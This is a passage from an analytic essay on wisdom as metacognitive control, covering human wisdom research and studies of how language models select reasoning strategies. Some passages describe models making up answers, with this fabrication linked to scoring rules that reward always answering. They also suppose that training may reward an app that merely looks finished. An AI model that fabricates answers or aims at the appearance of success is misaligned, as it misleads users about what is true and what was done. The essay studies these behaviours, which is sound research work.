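With *δ* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, cheating earns about 31, slightly more than honest dealing. In general, Leon does better by cheating whenever *q* is below (1 − *δ*) ÷ *δ*, which is one ninth here. Good metacognition may then make him worse, because he will be better at judging which clients are unlikely to find out.

The Folk Theorem also shows only that cooperation can be stable among people who value the future enough. It allows many other stable outcomes, including one in which nobody cooperates. Self-interest can therefore explain some of wise people's decency, mainly in families and small communities where everyone learns what the others have done. It does not explain why a wise person would be honest with a stranger who could never catch her lying.

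Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann offer three other lines of evidence that wisdom does not require prior moral commitments. One is that heightened moralisation is associated with political polarisation, value extremism and foolish rejection of scientific claims. This shows that moral fervour can make people less wise, but someone can care about others without moralising. Another is that moral values often compete, so people need metacognition to balance them. That is a good reason to think morality is insufficient for wisdom, but a person must already hold some values for those values to compete.

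Their last point is that many scientific tasks are ill-defined and have no clear moral side. A physicist deciding which of two unproven research programmes to join needs to judge their uncertain prospects and the limits of her knowledge, and it is hard to see what compassion would add. Ferrari points out that people consider Einstein wise for discovering deep truths about reality. The case for metacognition without morality is fairly strong for such problems. Leon's problem is different because other people bear the consequences of his decisions.

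Some evidence also suggests that wisdom affects how people use their other abilities. *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the journal *Intelligence* that found wisdom plays a key role in whether people use their creativity to benefit others. The finding would count against Leon's kind of wisdom only if the study's measure of wisdom left out concern for others. If the measure included it, the finding would mean little more than that people who care about others try to help them.

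### Practical wisdom and cleverness

Leon has what Aristotle called *deinotes*, or cleverness at achieving one's ends. Kristjánsson and colleagues distinguish this from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and *sophia*, or theoretical wisdom. Phronesis includes metacognition, but moral aims and emotions guide it. Leon asks only whether his plan will work, while a person with phronesis also asks whether it is worth carrying out.

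Kristjánsson and colleagues argue that their account explains behaviour better than the common wisdom model does. Their two main complaints about that model are that it neglects emotion and is vague about morality. Igor Grossmann, the model's first author, has himself called its notion of moral grounding "underspecified". Kristjánsson and colleagues also believe phronesis does more to move people from knowing what is right to doing it. They cite research from around 1980 that found only low correlations between people's stage of moral reasoning and their moral behaviour.

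Those correlations are a problem for anyone who expects good reasoning alone to produce wise action, but they do not show that phronesis supplies what is missing. If a person counts as having phronesis only when she acts well, saying that she acted well because of phronesis explains nothing. Researchers would need to measure moral motivation separately and show that it predicts behaviour beyond what metacognition predicts. Kristjánsson and colleagues accept that their account needs testing and that both models may turn out to be inadequate.

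Leon remains a counterexample to the definition claim, since he manages his strategies well and few people would call him wise. A defender can limit the difference claim to people who already care about others, so Leon is not a counterexample to it. Suppose three of Willa's friends know the family equally well and all want her children to reconcile. One of them may still give much better advice than the others, possibly because of how she questions and checks her own ideas.

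## Evidence from studies of people

To find out why one of Willa's three friends gives better advice than the other two, a researcher would need to know which strategies each friend has and how well that friend chooses among them. Wisdom researchers rarely measure these separately. They usually rate how people reflect on a problem, or have people rate themselves, and then check what the scores correlate with. The evidence these studies provide about metacognitive control depends on what the scores include.

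### What a wisdom score records

In a typical task, described in *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017), participants read a letter to an advice columnist from a woman whose sister-in-law has ordered an expensive headstone for her own dead parents and now wants her two brothers to pay their share. An interviewer asks what will happen next, why, and what should be done. Raters then check the answers for intellectual humility, attention to broader perspectives, awareness that relationships can change, and a search for compromise.

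People earn points for mentioning these themes and lose none for using one where it does not belong. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) had raters give a theme 1 point if it was absent, 2 for a passing mention, 4 if the writer described one instance in depth, and 5 for two or more. Someone who suggests that Dawn and her brothers split the bill scores higher on compromise than someone who says the brothers owe nothing for a purchase they never agreed to, whichever answer is better. Willa would question a compromise if one of her children were exploiting the other, but dropping the idea would not raise her score on this scale.

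An entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects that the field relies too much on questionnaires without context, which fail to assess how a strategy such as humility fits a particular situation. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale supplies some context by having people recall a difficult conflict and rate 21 statements about it, such as whether they put themselves in the other person's shoes. But people rate their own handling of the conflict, and someone who misjudged the situation may not recognize that her strategies didn't fit it.

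In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) describe a further problem with self-ratings as a potential paradox. Wise people know their limits and may rate themselves modestly, while foolish people may rate themselves highly because they don't notice theirs. Dong and colleagues also point out that a hard dilemma challenges people to do their best, whereas on a questionnaire they report what they usually do or what they did on one occasion.

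Different measures of wisdom usually correlate at only .20 to .40, which means that two measures typically share 4% to 16% of their variation (the square of the correlation). *How to measure wisdom* compares several measures, traces each one to a particular theory of wisdom, and finds large conceptual differences between the theories. A result obtained with one measure may therefore not appear with another.

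### Whether one controller lies behind the features

If a single controller were responsible for wise thinking, people who are good at one part of it should be good at the others. Grossmann reported in his 2017 review that these parts tend to converge on one underlying factor. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this idea on 499 North American adults over a year. Several times during the study, participants reconstructed a bad experience and rated how much they had used intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective taking, and search for compromise.

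Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of statistical model. In a latent-factor model, a hidden trait produces all the features, much as the temperature of a room moves every thermometer in it. Each feature has a loading, written λ, which says how strongly it reflects the trait. If the trait is the only thing the features have in common, then

correlation between features *i* and *j* = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose humility, perspective taking, recognition of change and compromise have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a single trait. Humility and perspective taking should then correlate at 0.56, and recognition of change and compromise at 0.30. The product of these two correlations is 0.168. Every other way of dividing the four features into two pairs gives the same product, because it multiplies the same four loadings. If real correlations differ from this pattern by more than chance would produce,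 one trait cannot explain them.

A network model represents the features as points, with no hidden trait behind them, and connects two points with a line if they are still related once the others are held constant. Willa might admit that she has heard only one side, which leads her to ask her son for his. His answer might then suggest an arrangement that both children could accept. Her humility, perspective taking and search for compromise would rise together because each led to the next. If she could not reach her son, her humility would do little to help her search for a compromise.

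The network model outperformed the latent-factor models. The features were less stable over time than personality traits or well-being, and how relevant people found them and how much they used them varied from one situation to another. Patterns within a person also differed from patterns between people. For example, people who are generally humble might also generally seek compromise, but not seek it more than usual on days when they are humbler.

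These results count against a general controller that raises or lowers all the features together, so it is unlikely that wise people simply do more of everything on the list. They also weaken the claim that skill in managing strategies transfers between areas of life. But a controller that picks a different metacognitive strategy for each problem would produce the same results. Daphne needs deference for her patient and Ron needs scenarios for his election, so if one person faced both problems, good control would make her scores vary.

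The statistical comparison has limits too. A network with enough lines can reproduce the correlations that a hidden trait would create, so a better fit does not rule out such a trait. A questionnaire about general personality will also tend to give steadier answers than one about whichever bad experience a person happened to recall.

Raters' scores for the same people are somewhat consistent over time. In the first diary experiment of Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, people's scores in two sessions about six weeks apart correlated at .48, so scores in one session predicted about 23% of the variation in the other. Grossmann's review cites studies in which younger adults gave wiser answers when the character in a dilemma was young, and older adults when the character was old, with the scenario otherwise identical. Familiarity with a stage of life seems to help, as someone who thinks wisdom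 lies in knowledge would expect.

### How far ability and personality explain the scores

A second test of the thesis is whether wisdom scores measure something that intelligence and personality tests miss. Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997), in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, recruited 125 people aged 19 to 87 in the Berlin area. Participants thought aloud about three dilemmas: a friend phones to say they have decided on suicide, people look back and realise they have not achieved what they planned, and a 14-year-old girl wants to leave home at once. Ten trained raters each scored the answers on one of the five Berlin criteria.

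The participants also completed 33 measures of intelligence, personality and what the researchers call the interface of the two. The interface measures included creativity, social intelligence and cognitive style, which is how a person prefers to use her abilities. The table gives results for the ten best predictors.

| Group | Measures among the best ten | Variation in wisdom scores explained by this group alone | Variation that only this group explained |
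|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Reasoning puzzles, vocabulary | 15% | 2% |
| Personality | Openness to experience, interest in others' motives | 23% | 2% |
| Interface | Creativity, five cognitive styles | 35% | 15% |

Together the ten measures explained 40% of the variation. All 33 explained about half, but that figure is inflated because, with only 125 people, 33 columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 27%. The usual correction lowers the estimate to roughly a third. In a 1998 study that Grossmann cites, standard measures of intelligence and personality accounted for only 14%. Wisdom scores therefore do not simply measure intelligence.

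The findings on cognitive styles offer some support for the thesis, because these styles concern how people use their minds rather than how able they are. High scorers on the dilemmas tended to say that they judge and compare. Low scorers more often said that they stuck to existing rules or felt torn between many goals. These answers describe how people manage their thinking, but they are self-reports.

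The one behavioural test of this kind, the Matching Familiar Figures Test, gave no such support. People have to find the picture that exactly matches another, and those who answer too fast make mistakes. Holding back a hasty answer is a simple form of control, and Staudinger and colleagues expected it to be related to wisdom, but they found no relationship. They suggest that the trade-off between speed and accuracy did not matter in the dilemmas, where nobody had to hurry. That is plausible, and it also shows that one kind of control may reveal little about another.

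Even after all 33 measures were taken into account, people's wisdom scores on two dilemmas improved the prediction of their score on the third by 7 percentage points for the suicide call, 24 for the disappointed life and 25 for the family problem. What the wisdom scores still had in common could be metacognition, but it could equally be knowledge of life, because two of the five Berlin criteria assess factual and procedural knowledge, and the researchers averaged all five into one score. In earlier work by the same group, people with training and practice in a human-service profession did better on such dilemmas, and they could have gained from a larger stock of strategies, better selection among them, or both.

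Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, pooled three decades of findings. Openness to experience and well-being, especially well-being that involves personal growth, correlated with wisdom whether researchers used self-ratings or rated performance. This consistency is notable because the measures agree only weakly with one another. But openness would correlate with wisdom whether wisdom lies in object-level strategies or in metacognitive control, because an open person is likely both to pick up more maxims and stories over a lifetime and to be readier to abandon one that does not fit.

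### Other people's problems and one's own

Correlations between people leave this ambiguity because those who score higher may differ in what they know. Comparing how people reason about their own problems and about other people's avoids part of this difficulty. In 2014, Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross reported that people reason more wisely about other people's problems in close relationships than about their own. This pattern is called "Solomon's paradox", after the biblical king who judged others wisely but ran his own life badly. The gap disappeared, among both younger and older adults, when people took a more distanced view of themselves. Lin, Zheng and Wang examined the paradox in a 2023 meta-analysis.

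This is some of the best evidence for a version of the thesis. Someone who can advise a friend to hear the other side before ending a marriage still knows that strategy when her own marriage is in trouble, but she fails to use it. If most people are like this, they fall short in regulation more than in knowledge, which is the shortfall claim.

Part of the gap may arise because people usually know less about a friend's marriage than about their own, so they are right to express more uncertainty about it, and raters will credit them with more humility. This cannot easily explain why taking a distanced view closed the gap, since people know just as much about their own marriage when they think about it from outside. Distance may improve how people monitor their thinking, or it may calm them. If it calms them, the result could support Glück and Weststrate's theory, which treats emotion regulation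 as a separate component of wisdom.

### Practising distance in a diary

Those experiments used hypothetical scenarios and lasted a single session. To see whether practice has a lasting effect on how people handle real conflicts, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues had people keep diaries. In the first experiment, 149 Canadian adults, many of them students, wrote each day for four weeks about a social event from that day. Researchers randomly assigned half to write about themselves in the third person, so that someone named Chris would write "Chris thinks". The others wrote in the first person. A week before and a week after the diary period, everyone described a recent conflict in the laboratory, and raters who did not know which group each person was in scored these accounts.

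The third-person writers improved (*r* = .117) and the first-person writers did not (*r* = .019). These changes differed by a statistically significant amount, but the two groups' final scores did not (*r* = .052). Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect the groups' starting scores, although those did not differ significantly either.

The second experiment was larger and shorter. It began with 406 American and Canadian adults, who kept an online diary for a week, and it added a group with no instructions about pronouns. All three groups improved, but the third-person group improved most (*r* = .186, compared with .102 and .089 for the other two). This time, the third-person group's final scores were significantly higher than those of either other group (*r* = .080 in both comparisons). If we treat that figure as a simple difference between two equal-sized groups, a randomly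 chosen third-person writer would score higher than a randomly chosen first-person writer about 54 or 55 times in 100.

Grossmann and colleagues call the effects small to moderate and say they need independent replication before people can be confident in them. All groups in the second experiment improved, but neither experiment had a group that kept no diary, so the improvement could come from writing or from doing the task twice. People also only partly adopted the habit of writing about themselves in the third person. On days when participants in the first experiment got no instructions about pronouns, 16% of the trained group's self-references were in the third person, compared with 6% in the other group.

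The first experiment provides weak evidence against a single controller. Third-person writers showed more humility, more attention to other people's perspectives and more effort to resolve the conflict, but they did not become more likely to recognise change or look for compromise. A controller that governed all five should have raised them together. The evidence is weak because all five did rise in the second experiment.

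The researchers suggest that distance improves wise reasoning by widening people's focus. After the training, third-person writers used relatively more words like "us" and "our" and fewer like "me" and "mine". This shift statistically accounted for only about 14% of their gain in wise reasoning.

Third-person writing does not teach people new maxims about marriage or money. If it makes them reason better, they must be making better use of the strategies they already have, so the experiments support the claim that people can improve without learning more strategies. The experiments do not show that participants chose better strategies. Willa could write a humble, sympathetic diary entry and then give her children the same advice as before. A follow-up survey a month after the first experiment did find more positive feelings towards close others in conflicts, which suggests some effect beyond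 the writing, but these feelings were also self-reported.

The researchers measured wise reasoning before and after the training, but only about conflicts or irritating encounters between individuals. Grossmann and colleagues leave open whether the training would help with political or financial decisions, so the experiments cannot establish the transfer claim for problems like Ron's or the shopkeeper's.

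### Cooperation and polarization

Grossmann and colleagues write that wise reasoning, unlike general cognitive ability, predicts prosocial behaviour. They cite work including *Wise deliberation sustains cooperation*, a 2017 paper by Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel.

Evidence about behaviour has an obvious advantage over ratings of what people write, but cooperation alone does not show that someone is better at selecting strategies. A person who follows the rule "always contribute your share" will cooperate reliably without ever considering another rule. Researchers could change the partner to tell her apart from someone who selects strategies well. The good selector should cooperate with a partner who returns the favour and reconsider when a partner keeps taking advantage.

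In 2021, Brienza, Kung and Chao studied how wise reasoning relates to attitude polarization and to positive attitudes between groups. Causation could run in either direction in any such relationship. Wise reasoning might soften someone's view of her political opponents, or she might find it easy to take their perspective because she never disliked them much. Another factor, such as having friends on both sides, could lead to both wiser reasoning and a milder view of opponents.

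Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom in time*, say that humility, open-mindedness and perspective taking help reduce polarization and misinformation. But their systematic review found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops and what effects it has rest on data collected at a single point in time. Such data can show that wiser reasoners differ from other people, but give little reason to think that making someone reason more wisely would change their politics.

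Smith and colleagues' year-long study gives better evidence about the order of events. People who reported more distress and more self-distancing than usual at one point reported more of the wisdom features three months later. Social support did not show this pattern. The order is at least consistent with self-distancing having an effect, and the finding fits the diary experiments. The result for distress is more surprising, because people easily lose their judgment when they are upset. Perhaps distress impairs judgment during a quarrel but gives people a reason to think harder about the next one.

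### An experiment to separate the two layers

None of these studies measured how well people could use each of their strategies, so none could show whether wiser people had better strategies or chose among them better. The laboratory experiments on sorting and gambling came closer because the researchers knew which strategy suited each problem. A similar design could work for problems more like Willa's.

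Researchers could collect several hundred past disputes about money, some in families and some in small firms, in which a mediator had proposed an arrangement. For each dispute they would record whether both sides were still keeping to the arrangement a year later. Participants would read a dispute and predict whether the arrangement lasted. They could use one of three strategies:

- compare the dispute with similar ones they know of
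- imagine how the arrangement might break down
- read the opinion of someone who knows both sides

In the first half of the experiment, the researchers would assign a strategy at random for each dispute, to find out how accurate each participant is with each strategy on each kind of dispute. In the second half, participants would choose for themselves. From the first half, the researchers could calculate *R*, the accuracy a participant would reach by choosing at random, and *B*, the accuracy she would reach by always using her best strategy for that kind of dispute. Her actual accuracy in the second half is *F*. Then

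selection score = (*F* − *R*) ÷ (*B* − *R*)

A score of 0 means that she chooses no better than chance, and 1 means that she always chooses her best strategy. Suppose one group now learns to carry out the three strategies better, while another practises only choosing among them. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Random choice (*R*) | Best choice (*B*) | Actual (*F*) | Selection score |
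|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 75% | 61% | 0.30 |
| After learning to use the strategies better | 65% | 85% | 71% | 0.30 |
| After practice in choosing | 55% | 75% | 71% | 0.80 |

Both groups gain ten percentage points in accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the final predictions would see no difference between them, although the first group improved its object-level strategies and the second improved its metacognitive control. Another group could learn a fourth strategy, to test whether having more strategies helps people who choose badly among them, and a control group could spend the same time keeping an ordinary diary.

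The researchers would need many disputes of each kind. With few disputes, a participant's best-scoring strategy will have scored best partly by luck, which makes *B* too high and her selection score too low. They could reduce the problem by identifying her best strategy on one set of disputes and measuring its accuracy on another.

The same data would test several readings of the thesis. To test the difference claim, researchers could check before any training whether participants' accuracy depends more on *B* or on their selection scores. To test the transfer claim, they could train people on family disputes and see whether selection scores also rise for disputes in firms. Participants could also write about a conflict of their own, and raters would score the writing for wise reasoning in the usual way. If high wise-reasoning scores correlated with high selection scores, that would be good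 reason to read the existing studies as evidence about metacognitive control. If they correlated with *B* instead, the ratings would mostly reflect the quality of people's strategies.

The design works because the past disputes have recorded outcomes, and that limits what it can measure. An arrangement may last for a year because Willa's daughter is too tired to object. Participants could become very good at predicting whether an arrangement will last without getting any better at judging whether it is fair to her.

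## Whether language models choose well among strategies

The experiment on past disputes would be easier to run on a language model, such as ChatGPT, than on people, because a model can judge the same dispute with each strategy without remembering its earlier judgments. Researchers could tell it which strategy to use, measure its accuracy with each, and then see which it picks on its own. If Johnson and colleagues are right that perspectival metacognition is the main weakness of current AI, the model should often pick the wrong strategy from several it can use, or keep using one that has failed.

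### The evidence for a weak link

Johnson and colleagues credit language models with some basic metacognition. Models can sort maths problems by the procedure that solves them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step led in the right direction. They are worse at detecting gaps in their knowledge. They often make up an answer instead of indicating that they lack one, and they misjudge their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence.

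The studies cited for these failings date from 2024 and 2025, and the article does not name the models they tested. Most of the failings also concern models' self-knowledge rather than their choice of method. Models can sort maths problems by procedure, which is the task closest to choosing a strategy. This evidence gives some reason to doubt that models are intellectually humble, but little reason to think they choose badly among methods.

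More recent models can also regulate how they decide, at least when they are told the stakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 simple choices, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. When told in the prompt that one answer carried a high risk, all three models adjusted their decisions accordingly. This is like raising a threshold, which is a form of control but does not require a model to change its method.

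On well-defined problems, models have improved enormously. One common measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, report that this figure rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. They argue that models nevertheless remain poor at recovering from mistakes. Their argument compares the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time (*t*₈₀) with the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time (*t*₅₀). If a model had the same chance *h* of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, then

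probability of success on a task of length *t* = e^(−*ht*)

*t*₈₀ ÷ *t*₅₀ = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Such a model's success rate would drop from 80% to 50% when tasks became about three times longer. For leading models from GPT-4 to Mythos, the same drop occurs when tasks become about five times longer, and for people, when they become about 25 times longer. Mineault and colleagues conclude that newer models make fewer errors per step but still get through long tasks in the same way, whereas people can notice an error and correct their course.

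The ratio is only indirect evidence of this ability. If some of the people tested could do almost all the tasks and others could do few, the group's success rate would fall slowly as the tasks got longer, even if nobody ever recovered from a mistake.

### A failure with three possible explanations

Mineault and colleagues also give an example of a model sticking with a bad method. They asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web app for practising three chess endgames in which the player can checkmate in one move. None could do this reliably from a single prompt, most often because the positions were illegal. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could get feedback on its work and had already imported software that can check chess positions, but after several failures it kept to its original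 approach instead of using that software.

This was an informal trial of one task, and Mineault and colleagues expect that later models may not make the same mistake. The example is still useful because the failure has at least three possible explanations. The model may be unable to write code to check a position. It may have this strategy but not recognise that the situation calls for it. Or training may have rewarded it for another goal, such as producing an app that looks finished. The first explanation is unlikely, because a model that can build a working chessboard can probably also call a function that checks a position. The example does not distinguish between the other two.

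### How models reason about ill-structured problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected about 192,000 reasoning traces (the texts models write while working towards an answer) from 18 models. They also recorded 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud about 30 problems, and had 15 of the models solve the same problems. Ten of the problems were story problems with a clear goal and method, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were ill-structured case analyses.

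The researchers listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as verifying a step, managing goals and selecting a strategy. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored each trace on each element as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). They then adjusted the scores for length, because longer traces contain more of the elements.

One of the diagnosis problems concerns a close friend who is attentive in person but takes a day or two to answer messages. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the friends had different communication styles. The participant planned to talk to the friend and, if the hurt continued, to consider whether the friendship was meeting their needs. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, this prepares for outcome monitoring, because the participant identified a sign that the first solution had failed.

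On ill-structured problems, people and models both used fewer of the 28 elements than on well-structured ones, but they differed in what they kept:

| Element | Change in people's scores | Change in models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| Self-awareness | +0.11 | −0.16 |
| Verifying steps and evaluating progress | Little change | Large fall |

Li and colleagues infer that people monitor their thinking more closely when they are uncertain, while models do so when an answer can be checked. If they are right, models monitor their thinking least on problems like Willa's.

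Research priorities may have contributed to this. Li and colleagues surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 54% deliberately included verification in the design, while only 13% deliberately included self-awareness. This partly supports Johnson and colleagues' view that researchers have neglected perspectival metacognition, but 58% of the papers addressed awareness of context, which is also perspectival. Li and colleagues found the papers by searching for each element separately, so the percentages do not describe the whole field.

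In the traces, models scored higher than people on strategy selection (0.84 against 0.66). People's scores were almost the same whether their answers were right (0.69) or wrong (0.65). The score records whether someone discusses the choice of approach, but it is a poor measure of whether the approach suits the problem. Ratings of wise reasoning in people have the same weakness.

The order of steps is more informative. On diagnosis problems, 45% of the models' traces began with reasoning from the given facts towards a solution, while successful traces tended to begin with identifying the features of the problem that mattered. This is only a correlation, however, and an easy problem may make it easier both to identify the important features and to reach the right answer.

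### What a better structure changed

To test whether the order of steps affects results, Li and colleagues turned the pattern found in successful traces into written instructions for each type of problem. For dilemmas, the instructions told a model to identify the competing positions, generate possible ways to resolve the conflict, and then work out where each one leads. They tested the instructions on 15 models, with 50 problems of each of 11 types. Each model had earlier answered half of its problems correctly, so the test could detect harm as well as improvement. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

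| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five most accurate | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

The strongest models improved without further training, so they must already have been able to carry out the steps. This is the best evidence that a model can have a strategy without selecting it. The weakest models lost accuracy overall. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding. Those models may be able to describe a strategy but not use it.

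The size of the gain on ill-structured problems is uncertain because of how the researchers graded the answers. When a problem had no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Guided answers may therefore have scored better partly because they resembled Claude's. This resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the strongest models also improved on well-structured problems, most of which have a known answer.

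The researchers also made part of the choice for the models. They classified each problem and supplied the plan for its type, so a model did not have to recognise that a problem was a dilemma. To show that the fit between plan and problem matters, they would need to compare these results with those from an equally detailed plan meant for a different type of problem. If the wrong plan helped just as much, the models would have lacked careful instructions of any kind rather than the right strategy.

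None of the 15 models was a leading commercial system like Mythos. The benefit of guidance grew with a model's accuracy, so a stronger model might gain even more. But it might gain nothing if it already picks a suitable structure by itself.

### When the strategy is missing

Some failures remain until a model learns something new. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar low level and received the same reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success across many attempts. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, but Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%.

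Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Johnson and colleagues would count checking results as outcome monitoring, and abandoning a failing approach is the kind of switch that Claude Code did not make in the chess task. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these behaviours beforehand, it went on to match or exceed Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, and filler text of the same length did not help, so Llama had evidently needed the behaviours themselves rather than more correct solutions or longer responses.

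Reinforcement learning could not supply the behaviours because it only strengthens what a model already does in some successful attempts. Each model made four attempts at every problem. If a behaviour appears in a proportion *p* of attempts, then

probability of seeing it at least once in four attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

A behaviour that appears in one attempt in five has a 59% chance of appearing at least once in four independent attempts, but one that appears in one attempt in a thousand has only a 0.4% chance. The attempt must also succeed before training can reinforce the behaviour. A strategy can therefore be effectively missing even if the model would very occasionally produce it.

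Because the examples changed the model, the experiment cannot show whether the original Llama would have backtracked if told to. Failure is also obvious in Countdown, because the model can see that 280 is not the target. A model that learns to change course in Countdown may not do so when it gets no sign that its advice to Willa was bad.

The experiment is also a reason to read traces with caution. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, such as noting that a result was too high. Later it tried one solution after another without comment until it found the right one. Some of the models in Li and colleagues' study may likewise have checked more than they wrote down.

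### When training rewards something else

Reward can also make a model stop using a strategy it has. When Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama four behaviours together, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Each of the weakened behaviours persisted when the researchers taught it with backtracking alone. If the model trained on all four were later given a problem best solved backwards, it might seem to choose its strategy badly, when its training had favoured other methods. Every condition rewarded solving Countdown problems, so the experiment does not show what happens when training rewards a different goal.

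Made-up answers are more likely to be a case of the wrong goal. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, attribute them partly to training and tests that reward a model for always answering. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so the model should admit ignorance. Making up answers, which Johnson and colleagues count as poor metacognition, may therefore be a good strategy under a badly designed scoring rule.

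### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Imagine that Willa describes her children's quarrel to a model, and it advises her to split the money equally without asking for her son's side. Researchers could run two tests on cases like this. In one, they would tell the model to ask for any facts it needs before giving advice, much as Li and colleagues supplied a structure. In the other, they would describe the case and ask only which of several strategies fits it. The three explanations predict different results:

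| Explanation | When told to ask for missing facts | When asked which strategy fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy missing | Asks useless questions | May or may not name the right one |
| Present but not selected | Asks useful questions | Often names the wrong one |
| Rewarded for another goal | Asks useful questions | Names the right one, but does not use it unprompted |

Instructing the model is enough to distinguish a missing strategy from the other two explanations. The second test is less decisive, because asking about strategies may lead the model to include something it would otherwise have left out. People can have a similar gap, advising friends better than they manage their own lives, without anyone having rewarded them for it.

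Researchers could test the effect of reward directly by training two copies of the model on the same cases, rewarding one for advice that users like immediately and the other for advice that takes account of what the son would have said. If both copies still named the right strategy when asked, but only the second used it unprompted, the difference would have to come from the reward.

A further step would test for rigidity by having Willa reply, after the model has given its advice, that her son repaid the disputed loan years ago. A model that switches strategies when one fails should reconsider whether there is anything to split, while a rigid one would suggest an equal split again in gentler words.

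### Why confidence is a different question

A model that judges its own accuracy well may still choose strategies badly. Yax and colleagues trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but on topics far from the training data, confidence mostly tracked how consistently a model would give the same answer. A model that always made the same mistake could therefore be very confident in it. Even a perfectly calibrated model could be 60% sure and right 60% of the time with one method when another method it could have used might be right 80% of the time.

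### Scoring models on wise reasoning

Johnson and colleagues propose giving models new versions of the social dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Human raters would score the answers, or other models would do so if their scores agreed with those of human raters. Some of the dilemmas should be ones that an AI system might itself face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. The article reports no scores from such a test, so the weak-link claim is not based on one.

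A high score would be hard to interpret because a language model can earn points by mentioning humility, other perspectives and compromise in every answer. Johnson and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a system could learn in training to imitate a wise person's decisions without the metacognition behind them.

Pairs of dilemmas that differ in one important fact would be a better test. In one version, Willa's children both have a fair claim to the money, while in the other, her daughter forged a signature to get it. A model that chooses well should suggest a compromise only in the first.

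## Building metacognitive control into AI systems

If a model recommends a compromise even when Willa's daughter forged a signature, its developers could train it differently or add a component that checks its advice. To choose between such remedies, Johnson and colleagues consider how people become wise. They suspect that people learn object-level strategies mainly from experience, including what others teach them, while metacognitive abilities are mainly evolutionary adaptations built into the brain. By analogy, an AI system could learn heuristics from data, but to gain metacognition it might need a different kind of training or a different architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts and the way information flows between them.

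### Whether people inherit or learn metacognition

Johnson and colleagues base the division on their contrast between domain-specific heuristics and metacognition that is useful in every domain. They add that developers who tried to write every wise heuristic by hand would probably fail, as the makers of rule-based expert systems did. They call their division a "starting point" and accept that culture also shapes metacognition and evolution also supplies some heuristics.

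Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, give reasons to doubt the part about metacognition. They distinguish implicit metacognition, which is automatic, from explicit metacognition, which people are conscious of and can usually put into words. A skilled typist who hits a wrong key automatically slows down a little on the next one, which is implicit, and can also report the mistake, which is explicit. Heyes and colleagues argue that people learn the explicit kind mostly from each other. Children have to learn to tell uncertainty from feelings such as fear, to interpret feelings of ease or difficulty, and to express confidence in a way that others understand.

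Several experiments support this view. People normally judge statements that are easy to process as more likely to be true. When researchers gave participants true statements that were hard to process and false ones that were easy, the participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsity. Schoolchildren whose teachers taught them to set goals and question themselves learned more from texts and in mathematics. In another study, feedback on people's confidence in a perceptual task also improved their calibration in a memory task. This provides some support for the transfer claim, at least between laboratory tasks.

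These results show that people can improve their metacognition by learning, but they tell us less about where the basic capacity comes from, since learning could also improve an inherited capacity. Heyes and colleagues allow that infants may inherit a core of implicit metacognition. They also say there is less evidence for their stronger claim, that cultures have refined metacognition over generations through a process like natural selection. Most of the experiments concern confidence, so they provide little evidence about how people learn to balance viewpoints.

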